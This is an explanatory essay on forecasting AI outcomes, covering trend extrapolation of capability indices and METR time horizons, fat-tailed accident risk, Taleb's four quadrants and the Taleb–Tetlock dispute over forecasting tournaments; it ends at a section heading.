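# Forecasting AI outcomes: when trends can be extrapolated and when extreme or nonlinear outcomes need other methods

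## Trends, tails and payoffs in AI forecasts

Forecasting AI outcomes means making predictions that can later be checked about what AI systems will be able to do, how widely people will use them and how much harm they will cause. Its methods come from statistics, economics and insurance. Much of the difficulty lies in matching the method to the question. Forecasters need different methods to predict the best AI model's score on a test next year, the share of work people will do with the help of AI in 2030, and the number of people the decade's worst AI accident will harm.

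The test score is the easiest to forecast. A single test is a poor measure of progress because, on most tests, the best models come close to full marks within years or even months, and the test no longer separates them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) addresses this by combining many tests into a capability index with one scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes such an index. The top score on it has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models (which work through a problem in steps before answering) came out. Extending this trend to 1 January 2027 gives a score of about 170, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176 for the next record-setting model. Although the trend has changed before (models without such reasoning gained only 6 points a year), the next record will not be ten times the last one.

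There is less evidence on the work question. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog post *Does generative AI save time at work?* puts the share of US work hours assisted by generative AI at 4.1% in late 2024 and 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked 339 experts to forecast the share for 2030, and the median answer was 18%. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed members of the public, who said 10%. The two groups disagree widely, but the share cannot exceed 100%.

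The accident question has no such ceiling, short of the world's population, and no long record to draw on. The worst accident of the decade might injure a dozen people or kill a million. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage. This estimate is useful, but it doesn't distinguish between an event that kills 50 people and one that kills 50 million.

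### Thin and fat tails

The "tail" of a distribution is the part that holds its rare, extreme values. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Nassim Taleb (2008) uses body weight and wealth to explain the two main types, thin tails and fat tails. Body weight is thin-tailed because its extremes are too rare and too small to dominate the total or the average. Adding the heaviest person alive to a group of 1,000 would barely change the group's total weight. Wealth is fat-tailed because a few extreme cases can make up most of the total. If Bill Gates joined the same group, he would hold nearly all of its wealth.

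The standard formula for a fat tail is the Pareto distribution:

P(X > x) = (x/L)^(−α), for x ≥ L

Here X is the uncertain quantity, L is its smallest possible value, and the left-hand side is the exceedance probability, the chance that X ends up above a threshold x. The exponent α is the tail index. The lower α is, the more slowly the probability of larger outcomes falls, and the fatter the tail. Doubling the threshold divides the exceedance probability by 2^α, however high the threshold already is, so the chance halves when α = 1 and drops to an eighth when α = 3. Under a normal distribution, by contrast, going from three standard deviations above the average to six cuts the probability from about one in 740 to about one in a billion.

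Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) gives the mean of a Pareto distribution as Lα/(α − 1), which is finite only when α is above 1. At 1 or below, the average of a growing sample never settles. The variance, the usual measure of spread, is finite only when α is above 2. Between 1 and 2 the mean is finite, but the sample average approaches it very slowly. If L = 1 and α = 1.1, for example, the mean is 11, but about 93% of draws fall below it, so a short record will usually make the process look milder than it is. A few years of small AI accidents may understate the risk of large ones for the same reason.

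Strictly speaking, a death toll cannot have an infinite mean, because the number of people is finite. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2020) treats quantities with a remote ceiling as if they had none. This is reasonable when the ceiling is millions of times higher than the ordinary case, but not for the share of work hours, which cannot exceed 100%.

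### Fast growth is not a fat tail

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. A quantity that grows by a constant percentage each year forms an increasingly steep curve on an ordinary scale but a straight line on a logarithmic one. This is a logarithmic trend, and the slope of the line is the growth rate. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of time horizons (the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete) so that progress lies roughly along a line.

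A quantity can grow explosively and still be predictable, though people often assume otherwise. Growth describes how the centre of a distribution moves over time, while a fat tail describes how widely outcomes can spread around that centre at a given date. According to a report on the Russian site ixbt.com, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the world's installed capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, with a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1. This estimate measures past growth, and Epoch AI expects slower growth from here. But it shows that a quantity can more than quadruple in a year while the uncertainty about it stays within about 10% either way. If this rate held, forecasters could predict future capacity by simple multiplication. By contrast, the yearly toll of a fat-tailed hazard can show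 no trend for decades before a single year outweighs all the others.

The confusion has some basis, because errors in a growth rate compound. Growth of 4.2-fold a year and growth of 5.1-fold a year lead to levels that differ by a factor of 2.6 after five years. If uncertainty about the rate follows a bell curve, uncertainty about the final level follows a lognormal distribution, which Taleb's book describes as thin-tailed when the variance is low and similar to a very fat-tailed distribution when the variance is high. So an exponential is easy to forecast a year or two ahead when its rate is well measured, but may not be thirty years ahead when the rate is uncertain.

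The forecast also depends on whether the trend is extended linearly or exponentially. The share of work hours that are AI-assisted would reach 12 or 13% by the end of 2030 if it kept rising by a fixed number of percentage points a year, but around 20% if it kept growing at a fixed percentage rate. Both curves pass through the same two measurements. The public's median forecast is nearer the lower figure, and the experts' is nearer the higher.

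### Feedback and threshold effects

Extrapolating a trend on either scale gives wrong forecasts when the process behind the trend changes. Arguments about AI often involve two kinds of change, which call for different evidence.

Feedback is a process in which a result speeds up its own further growth. Compound interest is feedback of constant strength, so it forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If the feedback strengthens, growth outpaces that line. Suppose a capability doubles in 12 months, and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. Five doublings then take about 40 months instead of 60. But after the first two, the gap is less than three months (21.6 against 24), which a forecaster with noisy data could easily miss. If the pattern continued, the doublings would become infinitely fast at 60 months. In reality something runs short first, and people disagree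 about what that will be and when it will happen.

People most expect such a feedback loop in AI research. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI uses the term recursive self-improvement for AI that accelerates the development of future AI. It estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a human two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, while humans remained central to the work. That is evidence about an input to AI progress. For evidence about the output, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* relays an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR credits most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. The loop therefore seems to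 exist, but a line fitted to past data cannot show whether it will keep strengthening.

In a threshold effect, a small change in an underlying measure produces a large change in outcome, even if the measure itself isn't accelerating. For example, if a task has 20 steps and every one must go right, a system that is 90% reliable at each step completes the task 12% of the time, while one that is 99% reliable completes it 82% of the time. Somewhere between those two levels of reliability, the system becomes useful to a business or a criminal.

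Software security may provide a real example of a threshold. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the release of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model able to find such flaws on its own. The timing is consistent with a threshold, but the increase could also reflect a concentrated effort, since Anthropic had enlisted partners to hunt for bugs with the model before its public release, and one month's count is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

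### What a forecast states, and how to score it

A yes-or-no question concerns only whether an event happens, while a magnitude question also concerns the size of the outcome. Taleb describes a trader who predicted that the market would rise but bet that it would fall. The prediction and the bet are consistent if, for example, the market has a 70% chance of rising by 1% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%. A rise is more likely, but the average change is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3%. The trader cares about the payoff, which is the gain or loss an outcome brings to the person deciding, and the expected payoff depends on both probability and size. Taleb's four-quadrant map classifies problems by whether they are yes-or-no or magnitude questions and by whether their tails are thin or fat.

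If a distribution has a thin tail, an outcome that exceeds a high threshold will usually exceed it by only a little, so the threshold is a good estimate of the outcome's size. If the distribution has a Pareto tail with tail index α above 1, the expected size of an outcome that exceeds a threshold K is Kα/(α − 1), which is the same multiple of K however high K is. With the experts' threshold of 50 deaths, the expected toll of an accident that exceeds it would be 75 if α were 3 and about 380 if α were 1.15. Nobody knows α for AI accidents, and the 62% forecast is compatible with either value.

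Taleb concludes from this that prediction markets, where people bet on events, are for fools outside simple cases such as elections. That seems too strong, because forecasters can ask about several thresholds, and each answer gives another point on the distribution. The same Forecasting Research Institute survey asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave this a 1% chance of happening by 2050 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Comparing these figures with the 62% gives a rough idea of how fast the probability falls as the harm grows. The comparison is only rough because the lower threshold also counts financial damage. The method cannot describe the tail beyond the highest threshold anyone asked about.

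Forecasters face a similar choice with quantities. They can give a point forecast, which is a single number, such as 170 for the capability index, or a full distribution, which attaches a probability to every range of outcomes. On the work-hours question, a thinly traded play-money market, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, had its midpoint at roughly 24%, above the experts' 18%. It also put a fifth of the probability outside its listed bands, which ran up to 50%, and a point forecast would have hidden that. Researchers can also ask experts for a distribution over levels of harm. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Westerman and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks. According to MIT FutureTech, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years 2025 to 2030.

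Judging a forecaster's probabilities requires many forecasts. Forecasters are calibrated if events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration alone is a weak test, because someone who always quotes the base rate (how often similar events have happened in the past) can be well calibrated without ever distinguishing a dangerous year from a safe one.

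The Brier score also rewards telling them apart. For yes-or-no questions, it is the average squared difference across forecasts between the stated probability and the result, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 62% scores (1 − 0.62)² = 0.14 if the event happens and 0.62² = 0.38 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

The Brier score is a crude measure of forecasts about rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance, another gives it 5%, and it doesn't happen. They score 0.0001 and 0.0025, a difference too small to notice among their other forecasts, even though the second forecaster thought the catastrophe five times as likely. If the disaster does happen, a given forecast gets the same score whether 50 people die or 50 million.

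Forecasters have four competing approaches to questions like these. Trend extrapolation fits a curve to past measurements and continues it forward. Calibrated judgement relies on probabilities from people or AI models with good track records, including superforecasters, who have proved accurate in forecasting tournaments. Forecasters who study the tail estimate how quickly the probability falls as the damage grows, and look for ways to limit the loss, rather than trying to predict the particular event. Causal models and scenarios (detailed, internally consistent courses of events) describe the mechanism behind a trend, so that a forecaster can ask what would make it speed up, stall or cross a threshold.

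## How forecasters sort questions by payoff and distribution shape

To choose among these approaches, a forecaster needs to know what depends on the answer and how far the answer could fall from the typical case. Taleb's four-quadrant map sorts questions by both. Psychologists and decision researchers have proposed other schemes, which mostly grade questions by how well anyone can assign them a probability. These writers largely agree on which questions are hard but disagree, at times bitterly, about how useful probabilities are for those questions.

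### Taleb's four quadrants

One axis of the map is the payoff. In *Errors, Robustness, and The Fourth Quadrant*, Taleb (2008) calls the payoff simple when it depends on a yes-or-no question, as in a bet on an election, and complex when it depends on how large the outcome is, as it does for an insurer or a health ministry.

A loss can also grow faster than the event that causes it. In the paper on binary forecasts, Taleb describes a simplified fund that earns one unit a day minus the square of that day's market move. In a week with five moves of 1 and two days of no movement, the fund gains 2. In a week with one move of 5 and six days of no movement, it loses 18. The average daily move is 0.71 in both weeks, so a forecaster who predicted an average below 1 would be right both times but go bust in the second week.

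The other axis is the tail, thin or fat. Crossing the two axes gives four kinds of question, and AI supplies examples of each.

| Payoff | Tail | What statistics can do, according to Taleb | An AI question of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Thin | Forecasting is safe | Will the top score on Epoch AI's capability index pass 170 by 1 January 2027? |
| Complex | Thin | Standard methods work well, with some risk from small samples and wrong models | What share of US work hours will involve AI in 2030, for a company deciding how many data centres to build? |
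| Simple | Fat | Errors do little harm, because extremes do not change the payoff | Will an AI-driven event kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, for someone betting a fixed sum? |
| Complex | Fat | No model is reliable for remote outcomes | How much damage will AI accidents do by 2050, for whoever has to pay? |

Taleb published two versions of the map, which number the middle rows differently but both call the bottom row the fourth quadrant. The two fat-tailed rows concern the same accidents. A gambler with $100 on the outcome loses $100 whether an accident kills 60 people or 60,000. A government that must treat the injured and compensate the families is in the fourth quadrant because its costs grow with the number of casualties. The quadrant therefore depends on the decision, not the topic. Taleb adds that few real decisions about fat-tailed things have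 simple payoffs.

The evidence behind the map comes from finance. Taleb measured the average size of extreme moves in 43 economic variables, from wheat to the Nikkei index. Moves of more than 5 times the average size averaged 6.5 times, moves of more than 10 times averaged 13.9, and the six moves of more than 20 times averaged 35.9. Under a normal distribution, the average of the moves beyond a threshold would get closer to the threshold as it rose. Large losses in one year also did not predict large losses in the next, although ordinary variation in one period did predict ordinary variation in the following one. A forecaster who extrapolates ordinary movements very well may therefore still be unable to predict extremes.

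Nobody has forty years of AI accidents to test in the same way, so forecasters have to sort these questions on other grounds. Taleb treats any quantity with an unknown distribution as fat-tailed, because mistaking a fat tail for a thin one is the more harmful error. On The Joe Walker Podcast, he said that calling a quantity thin-tailed requires an explanation that rules out extremes. A hormonal disorder might make a person five metres tall but never 500 kilometres tall, while prices have no such limit. By this standard, the share of work hours clearly counts as thin-tailed because it has a ceiling. The capability index counts as thin-tailed only over short periods. Its scores have risen in small steps so far, but no physical law limits the size of the next step, and stronger feedback would be a reason to expect bigger ones.

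The answer also depends on which quantity the forecaster measures. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) show in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* that a thin-tailed growth rate can produce a fat-tailed total. Suppose an outbreak grows by a factor of e^r, and the chance that r exceeds any positive value s is e^(−λs). The outbreak grows more than x-fold only when r exceeds ln x, which has probability x^(−λ). This is a Pareto tail with index λ, and it is fatter when the growth rate varies more. If the damage from AI misuse rose exponentially with some measure of capability, a small error in forecasting capability could make the damage forecast wrong by orders of magnitude.

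### Why a probability is not an exposure

An exposure is what someone stands to lose, and it depends on the whole range of bad outcomes. Call the loss X, pick a threshold K, and let G be the part of the expected loss that comes from outcomes above K. The tempting shortcut is to multiply K by the probability of exceeding it, but this counts every disaster as if it stopped at the threshold. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, give the full expression:

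G = K·P(X > K) + ∫ P(X > x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity

The formula comes from splitting each loss above K into K itself and the excess. The K parts contribute K·P(X > K). The excess can be divided into thin slices, and a loss includes the slice at level x only if it exceeds x, which has probability P(X > x). Adding up the slices, each weighted by its probability, gives the integral.

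For a Pareto tail, P(X > x) equals P(X > K)·(K/x)^α. If α is above 1, the integral comes to K·P(X > K)/(α − 1), and so

G = K·P(X > K)·α/(α − 1)

For a 1% chance of a loss above $1 billion, the shortcut gives $10 million. At α = 3 the integral adds $5 million, so G is $15 million. At α = 1.1 it adds $100 million, so G is $110 million. At α of 1 or less the integral has no finite value, so in practice the expected loss depends on the maximum possible damage. Two forecasters could agree on the 1% and get the same score for it, yet their estimates of a fair insurance premium could differ by a factor of seven.

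The shortcut does little harm when tails are thin. Taleb calculates that under a normal distribution, the true figure is 1.36 times the shortcut's estimate at a threshold with a 10% chance of being exceeded, and only 1.06 times at a threshold with a one in 10,000 chance. For a Pareto tail with α = 1.1, the true figure is 11 times the estimate at every threshold.

The probability and the exposure can move in opposite directions. If the standard deviation of a lognormal quantity's logarithm triples from 1 to 3 while its mean stays fixed, the chance of exceeding the mean falls from 31% to 7%, but the share of the mean that comes from outcomes above it rises from 69% to 93%. Someone who learned only that large AI accidents had become less likely would therefore not know whether the expected damage had fallen.

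Taleb's favourite case is Morgan Stanley, which in 2007 expected property prices to fall. It took a position that would profit from a mild decline but lose heavily from a severe one. The decline was severe, and the bank lost about $10 billion.

Prediction markets now sell something similar to the public: event contracts, which pay a fixed sum if something happens. Fortune (2025) reports that the markets' backers promote these contracts as a way for investors to hedge their portfolios. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026) puts trading on public markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi at billions of dollars a month. Suppose a company held a contract that paid $1 billion if an AI accident cost it more than $1 billion. The payment would cover two thirds of the average loss from such an accident at α = 3, but only one eleventh at α = 1.1.

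By the same formula, asking about several thresholds recovers a larger share of the exposure when α is higher. Perfect probabilities for every threshold from $1 billion to $10 billion would account for nearly all of the $15 million at α = 3, but only $31 million of the $110 million at α = 1.1.

### Changing the exposure

Taleb advises leaving the fourth quadrant by changing the payoff, and the same arithmetic shows why. Suppose an insurer covers the loss in the example but caps its payout at $10 billion. Its expected payout is then about $15 million at α = 3, $31 million at α = 1.1, and $33 million at α = 1, where the uncapped loss has no finite expected value. The insurer is still just as uncertain about α, but its expected payout now varies by only a factor of about two across these values.

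Taleb also recommends spare capacity, such as idle capital and low debt, and compares it to having a second kidney. Spare capacity lowers efficiency in ordinary years.

This advice has limits for AI. A cap protects the insurer, but others still bear any damage above $10 billion, so contracts can't move society as a whole out of the fourth quadrant. Taleb notes that many capped claims can add up to a loss almost as bad as an uncapped one, which would be a danger if thousands of policyholders relied on the same faulty model. He also assumes that people can change their payoff but not the distribution. That assumption fits a trader better than an AI developer, who can make an accident less likely by testing a model for longer or not releasing it.

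### The dispute over forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, people assign probabilities to specified events and the organisers score their forecasts. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist whose research identified the superforecasters, started as Taleb's co-author, and the two then argued for a decade about what these tournaments are good for.

In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, Taleb and Tetlock (2013) separated yes-or-no predictions from open-ended "vanilla" exposures, which can take many values. They warned that hedging vanilla exposures with yes-or-no bets could be disastrous. The extract in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* uses the First World War as its example. A few observers saw that the great powers might fight, but virtually nobody foresaw twenty million deaths. In *Separating the Verbalistic from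 the Mathematical in Risk and Decisions*, a working paper that shares passages with the joint one, Taleb grants that people can learn to make yes-or-no predictions well over short periods with quick feedback, but adds that getting better at them can leave people oblivious to catastrophic exposures.

The tone changed with COVID-19. In June 2020, Taleb (2020) wrote that anyone who had forecast a single figure for the pandemic would have been wrong even if the figure had come out right. His paper with Bar-Yam and Cirillo, published in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2022, developed this into a general argument against such forecasts. Taleb and colleagues estimated that pandemic deaths have a tail exponent α below 1, where sample averages never settle, and concluded that nobody can forecast such quantities. They advise treating anything with α up to 2.5 as unforecastable in practice.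 They calculate that at α of about 1.13, a sample needs 10^14 observations to be as reliable as 30 from a normal distribution.

They argued that tournaments avoid the difficulty by asking for exceedance probabilities (the chance that a quantity passes a given threshold), which are easy to score but useless for managing risk. They called this practice the "superforecasting" masquerade and recommended extreme value theory, which estimates the tail from the largest observations. They conceded that some risk claims are frivolous, and they limited their case for precaution to processes that multiply and threaten whole systems.

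Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that the tournaments were not designed to map the tails of distributions. US intelligence agencies had sponsored them to improve analysts' answers to questions that would soon resolve. On more than 400 questions over four years, the superforecasting programme's Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its comparison groups, which included a prediction market of analysts with access to classified information.

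Tetlock and colleagues then reframed the disagreement as a question of how many false alarms a forecaster must accept to catch a given share of real threats. They illustrated this tradeoff with hypothetical curves roughly in line with tournament results.

| Share of real threats caught | False-alarm rate, superforecasters | False-alarm rate, ordinary forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
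| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

Forecasting tournaments are meant to move people onto the better curve, where they catch more real threats for the same number of false alarms. Taleb wants policymakers to move far along whichever curve they are on and tolerate the extra false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidate threats are real. Superforecasters would raise 158 false alarms to catch half of them and 891 to catch 99%. No government can act on 891 false alarms, so someone has to rank the threats, and Tetlock and colleagues argue that any ranking rests on probability judgements, whether stated or not. Without those judgements, anyone with a worst-case scenario could veto genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider.

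Tetlock and colleagues also conceded that the curves become unreliable when tails are fat, and that nobody had tested whether superforecasting methods produce teams that can handle tail risks. They saw sound statistical reasons to expect the methods' benefit to shrink towards zero as events get rarer.

Part of the reason is how scoring works. If an event's true probability is p and a forecaster says q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Since p(1 − p) is the same for everyone, differences in expected score depend only on how close each forecast is to p. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) points out that this lets us compare forecasters even though nobody ever learns the true probabilities. But when p is small, the comparison takes more independent questions than catastrophes provide. Telling a forecaster who correctly says 1% from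 one who says 5%, with a margin of two standard deviations, takes about 100 questions. For 0.1% and 0.5%, it takes about 1,000.

In 2023 Taleb and colleagues rejected the offer of peace. They denied that the two programmes were complementary, and said that the joint paper of 2013 had claimed the exact opposite. They also had a new result, about how errors in probability translate into errors in size. Turning the Pareto formula round gives the loss that has a given probability P of being exceeded:

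K = L·P^(−1/α)

A forecaster who says 1% when the truth is 0.1% is off by less than one percentage point, which barely affects a Brier score. But the loss K with a chance P of 0.1% is 10^(1/α) times the loss with a 1% chance, or about twice as large at α = 3, eight times at α = 1.1 and 100 times at α = 0.5. As P approaches zero, the possible error in K grows without limit. Taleb and colleagues model the uncertainty about P with a beta distribution, in which a lower value of the parameter a puts more weight near zero. The expected value of K is then finite only if α is greater than 1/a.

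Under the formula, G is proportional to P for a fixed threshold and a given α above 1, so evidence that raises the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 10% multiplies the exposure by ten. This does not support their conclusion that being good at predicting P gives no information about G. Their argument is stronger when the shape of the distribution is changing. P can then fall while G rises, as in the lognormal example, and a forecaster who tracks only P will wrongly conclude that the risk is falling.

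Each side also chose an example that suits its argument. Taleb and colleagues ask whether refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make a difference in any practical situation. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent US president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if early warnings had raised the chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%. One can reasonably answer that the first change would make no difference and that the second would have justified quite a lot of action.

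Tetlock and Taleb still disagree, but less than their insults suggest. Both accept that yes-or-no forecasts suit some questions and that these forecasts don't measure the size of a disaster. Tetlock seems right that nobody can set priorities without probabilities, since Taleb's own exception for frivolous claims requires someone to judge which claims are frivolous. Taleb has reasonable doubts about whether skill in forecasting tournaments carries over to rare events, which is still an open question. But his alternative, extreme value theory, also has problems. In 2008 he wrote that it solves little, because small errors in α change the answer so much, and that it had failed completely in the financial crisis.

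### Grading questions by how uncertain they are

The designers of the intelligence tournaments wanted questions that were neither hopeless nor trivial, so they chose events that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. The experts' 62% estimate for a serious AI-driven event by the end of 2050 falls within that range, but their 1% to 5% estimate for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity does not, so success in these tournaments is little evidence that the lower estimate can be trusted. The tournaments also needed questions that could be answered quickly, which rules out the 2050 question. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, said that on questions five years ahead, hardly anyone does appreciably better than chance, and those who do are no better than simple extrapolation.

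For events outside the zone, Tetlock proposed a scale from white swans to black swans. A black swan, in Taleb's usage, is an unpredictable event with a huge impact. Tetlock pointed out that official lists of black swans include familiar risks, such as pandemics and cyberattacks, which are really grey swans. Truly black swans sound preposterous beforehand. In the 1960s, RAND Corporation experts predicted permanent lunar bases and a single cure for cancer, but missed the internet and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

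Forecasters can do more about grey swans than black ones. Tetlock suggests looking for early-warning signs, which can become tournament questions, and checking forecasts for coherence when nobody can check them for accuracy. For example, a person who gives the same probability to being paralysed in a car accident within a week and within a year has made an error, whatever the true figures are. An expert on AI risk would make the same kind of error by rating an event with a million deaths as more likely than one with at least 50. Tetlock and colleagues later placed COVID-19 nearer to white than to black, because textbooks had warned of such a pandemic for 20 years.

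The economist John Maynard Keynes graded uncertainty in a similar way in a passage that the website Commoncog quotes. He called life expectancy only slightly uncertain and the weather moderately so. He thought there was no scientific basis for assigning any probability to the prospect of a European war or the price of copper in twenty years. Commoncog finds *Superforecasting*, by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, remarkable for arguing that people can put numbers on such things.

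Writers on business strategy and policy have sorted uncertainty into explicit levels. *Strategy Under Uncertainty* (Courtney, Kirkland and Viguerie, 1997) distinguishes four. At the first level, the future is clear enough for a single forecast, as with next year's capability index. At the second, there are a few distinct alternatives, such as whether or not a government licenses frontier models. At the third, the outcome could fall anywhere in a continuous range, as with the share of work hours that involve AI in 2030. At the fourth, nobody can bound the range, and the worst AI accident by 2050 probably belongs there.

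*Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003) classifies uncertainty by how much the analyst knows. With statistical uncertainty, the analyst can give probabilities. With scenario uncertainty, the analyst can list possible outcomes but not say how likely each one is. The level beyond that is ignorance, which the analyst may or may not recognise. Unlike Taleb's map, which puts every unknown distribution in the fat-tailed class, these levels usefully separate a question with a known fat tail from one that nobody understands. But they don't account for the payoff, so they can't distinguish a question where a small error could be ruinous from one where a large error would be harmless.

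### Outcomes with two peaks

A distribution can also have two peaks, with most of the probability around two separate values and little in between, which is different from having a fat tail. Malcolm Murray, who works on AI risk management, argues that a median misleads in such cases. Suppose there is a 55% chance that AI research runs into limits and some measure of progress grows by about 10% a year, and a 45% chance that feedback takes hold and it grows by about 100%. The median is close to 10%, which doesn't show that the other outcome is almost as likely. If new evidence moves ten percentage points of probability from the slow case to the fast one, the median jumps to nearly 100%. The mean also misleads, because before that shift it is about 50% a year, which hardly anyone expects.

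Surveys can hide a split among experts in the same way. If 60 experts out of 100 give a catastrophe a 1% chance and the other 40 give it 50%, the median is 1%.

Forecasters can handle a distribution with two peaks by estimating the probability of each scenario and forecasting separately within each. The Forecasting Research Institute comes close to this by asking separate questions about catastrophe under slow and rapid AI progress. Someone who thinks the two scenarios are equally likely, and rules out anything in between, can average the 1% and 5% forecasts to get a 3% chance. By 2030, they should know which forecast to use.

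## The case for extrapolating trends

Trend extrapolation assumes that whatever drove past progress will keep producing it at about the same rate, so the forecaster doesn't have to list scenarios or assign them probabilities. For AI, this assumption has a good record. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. During those years, developers first made their models much larger and then trained them to reason in steps. Ge, Bastani and Bastani argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) that a plateau may be near, but they acknowledge that many researchers believed progress was levelling off before the reasoning models came out. Someone who had ignored those researchers and extrapolated the trend would have predicted too little progress.

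Progress is steady partly because it has several inputs, which rarely stall together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed to reach a given capability about sixfold each year. At that rate, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year on the paper's scale if developers stopped adding computing power, compared with 0.55 for the actual trend. The estimate is rough, because it is based on three families of models and the yearly gain could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units. But it suggests that progress would continue more slowly if one input stalled.

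Extrapolators also distrust arguments that a trend must stop. People made plausible arguments about earlier obstacles too, and the trend already reflects the work that overcame them. Tetlock has remarked that the best forecasters do no better than simple extrapolation five years ahead, which also supports relying on the trend.

Extrapolating a trend has five steps: choosing a measure, plotting it on a scale where progress is roughly linear, fitting a line, checking whether the slope has changed, and stating an interval for the forecast. Choosing the measure takes most of the work.

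### How METR builds a time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a person needs to complete it. Unlike a percentage score, this measure has no upper limit.

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do timed tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result. METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. When it has no usable human time, it uses an expert's estimate.

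An AI model then tries each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures. If t is the length of a task, the model's chance of completing it is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The chance of success is 50% when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other parameter, β, sets how steeply it falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β). With h at 12 hours, the 80% horizon is three hours if β is 1 and about 1.2 hours if β is 0.6. METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, are close to the second case.

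The time horizon describes the difficulty of the task, though people often take it for the length of time an AI can work alone. The AI usually finishes the task several times faster than a person. At a 50% horizon, the chance of success can still vary widely between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

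The time horizon depends heavily on the kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes for science questions, mathematics contests and software, all doubling every two to six months. For tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of h against each model's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. The straight-line trend is a real finding because METR estimates h without using release dates, so the points could have formed a curve, a plateau or a scatter.

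### How a capability index joins many tests

A capability index has no natural unit like hours, but it can draw on far more tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* models the score of AI model m on benchmark b as

score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark with α_b = 2, a year of progress at 0.55 units raises the top score from 50% to 75%, a second year raises it to 90%, and a third to 96%. The score gains shrink each year even though capability rises by the same amount.

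The tests can be joined because some models have taken both an old test and a new one. Their scores show how much harder the new one is, which allows a comparison between models that never took the same test. The paper fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The formula depends only on differences, so the paper also has to choose a zero and a unit for the scale, and it takes both from an easy benchmark called WinoGrande. On this scale GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, a gap of about one year's progress.

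The formula contains no dates, yet the best models' capabilities rise roughly in a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). The paper then back-tests the method by making the forecast someone could have made at an earlier date and comparing it with what followed. It chose September 2024, the worst time to extrapolate from, because every model that later set a record was a reasoning model. The forecast was slightly too low over the next year.

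Extending the line to October 2028 gives a capability of about 4.4. The paper converts this into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

### Fitting the line and checking its slope

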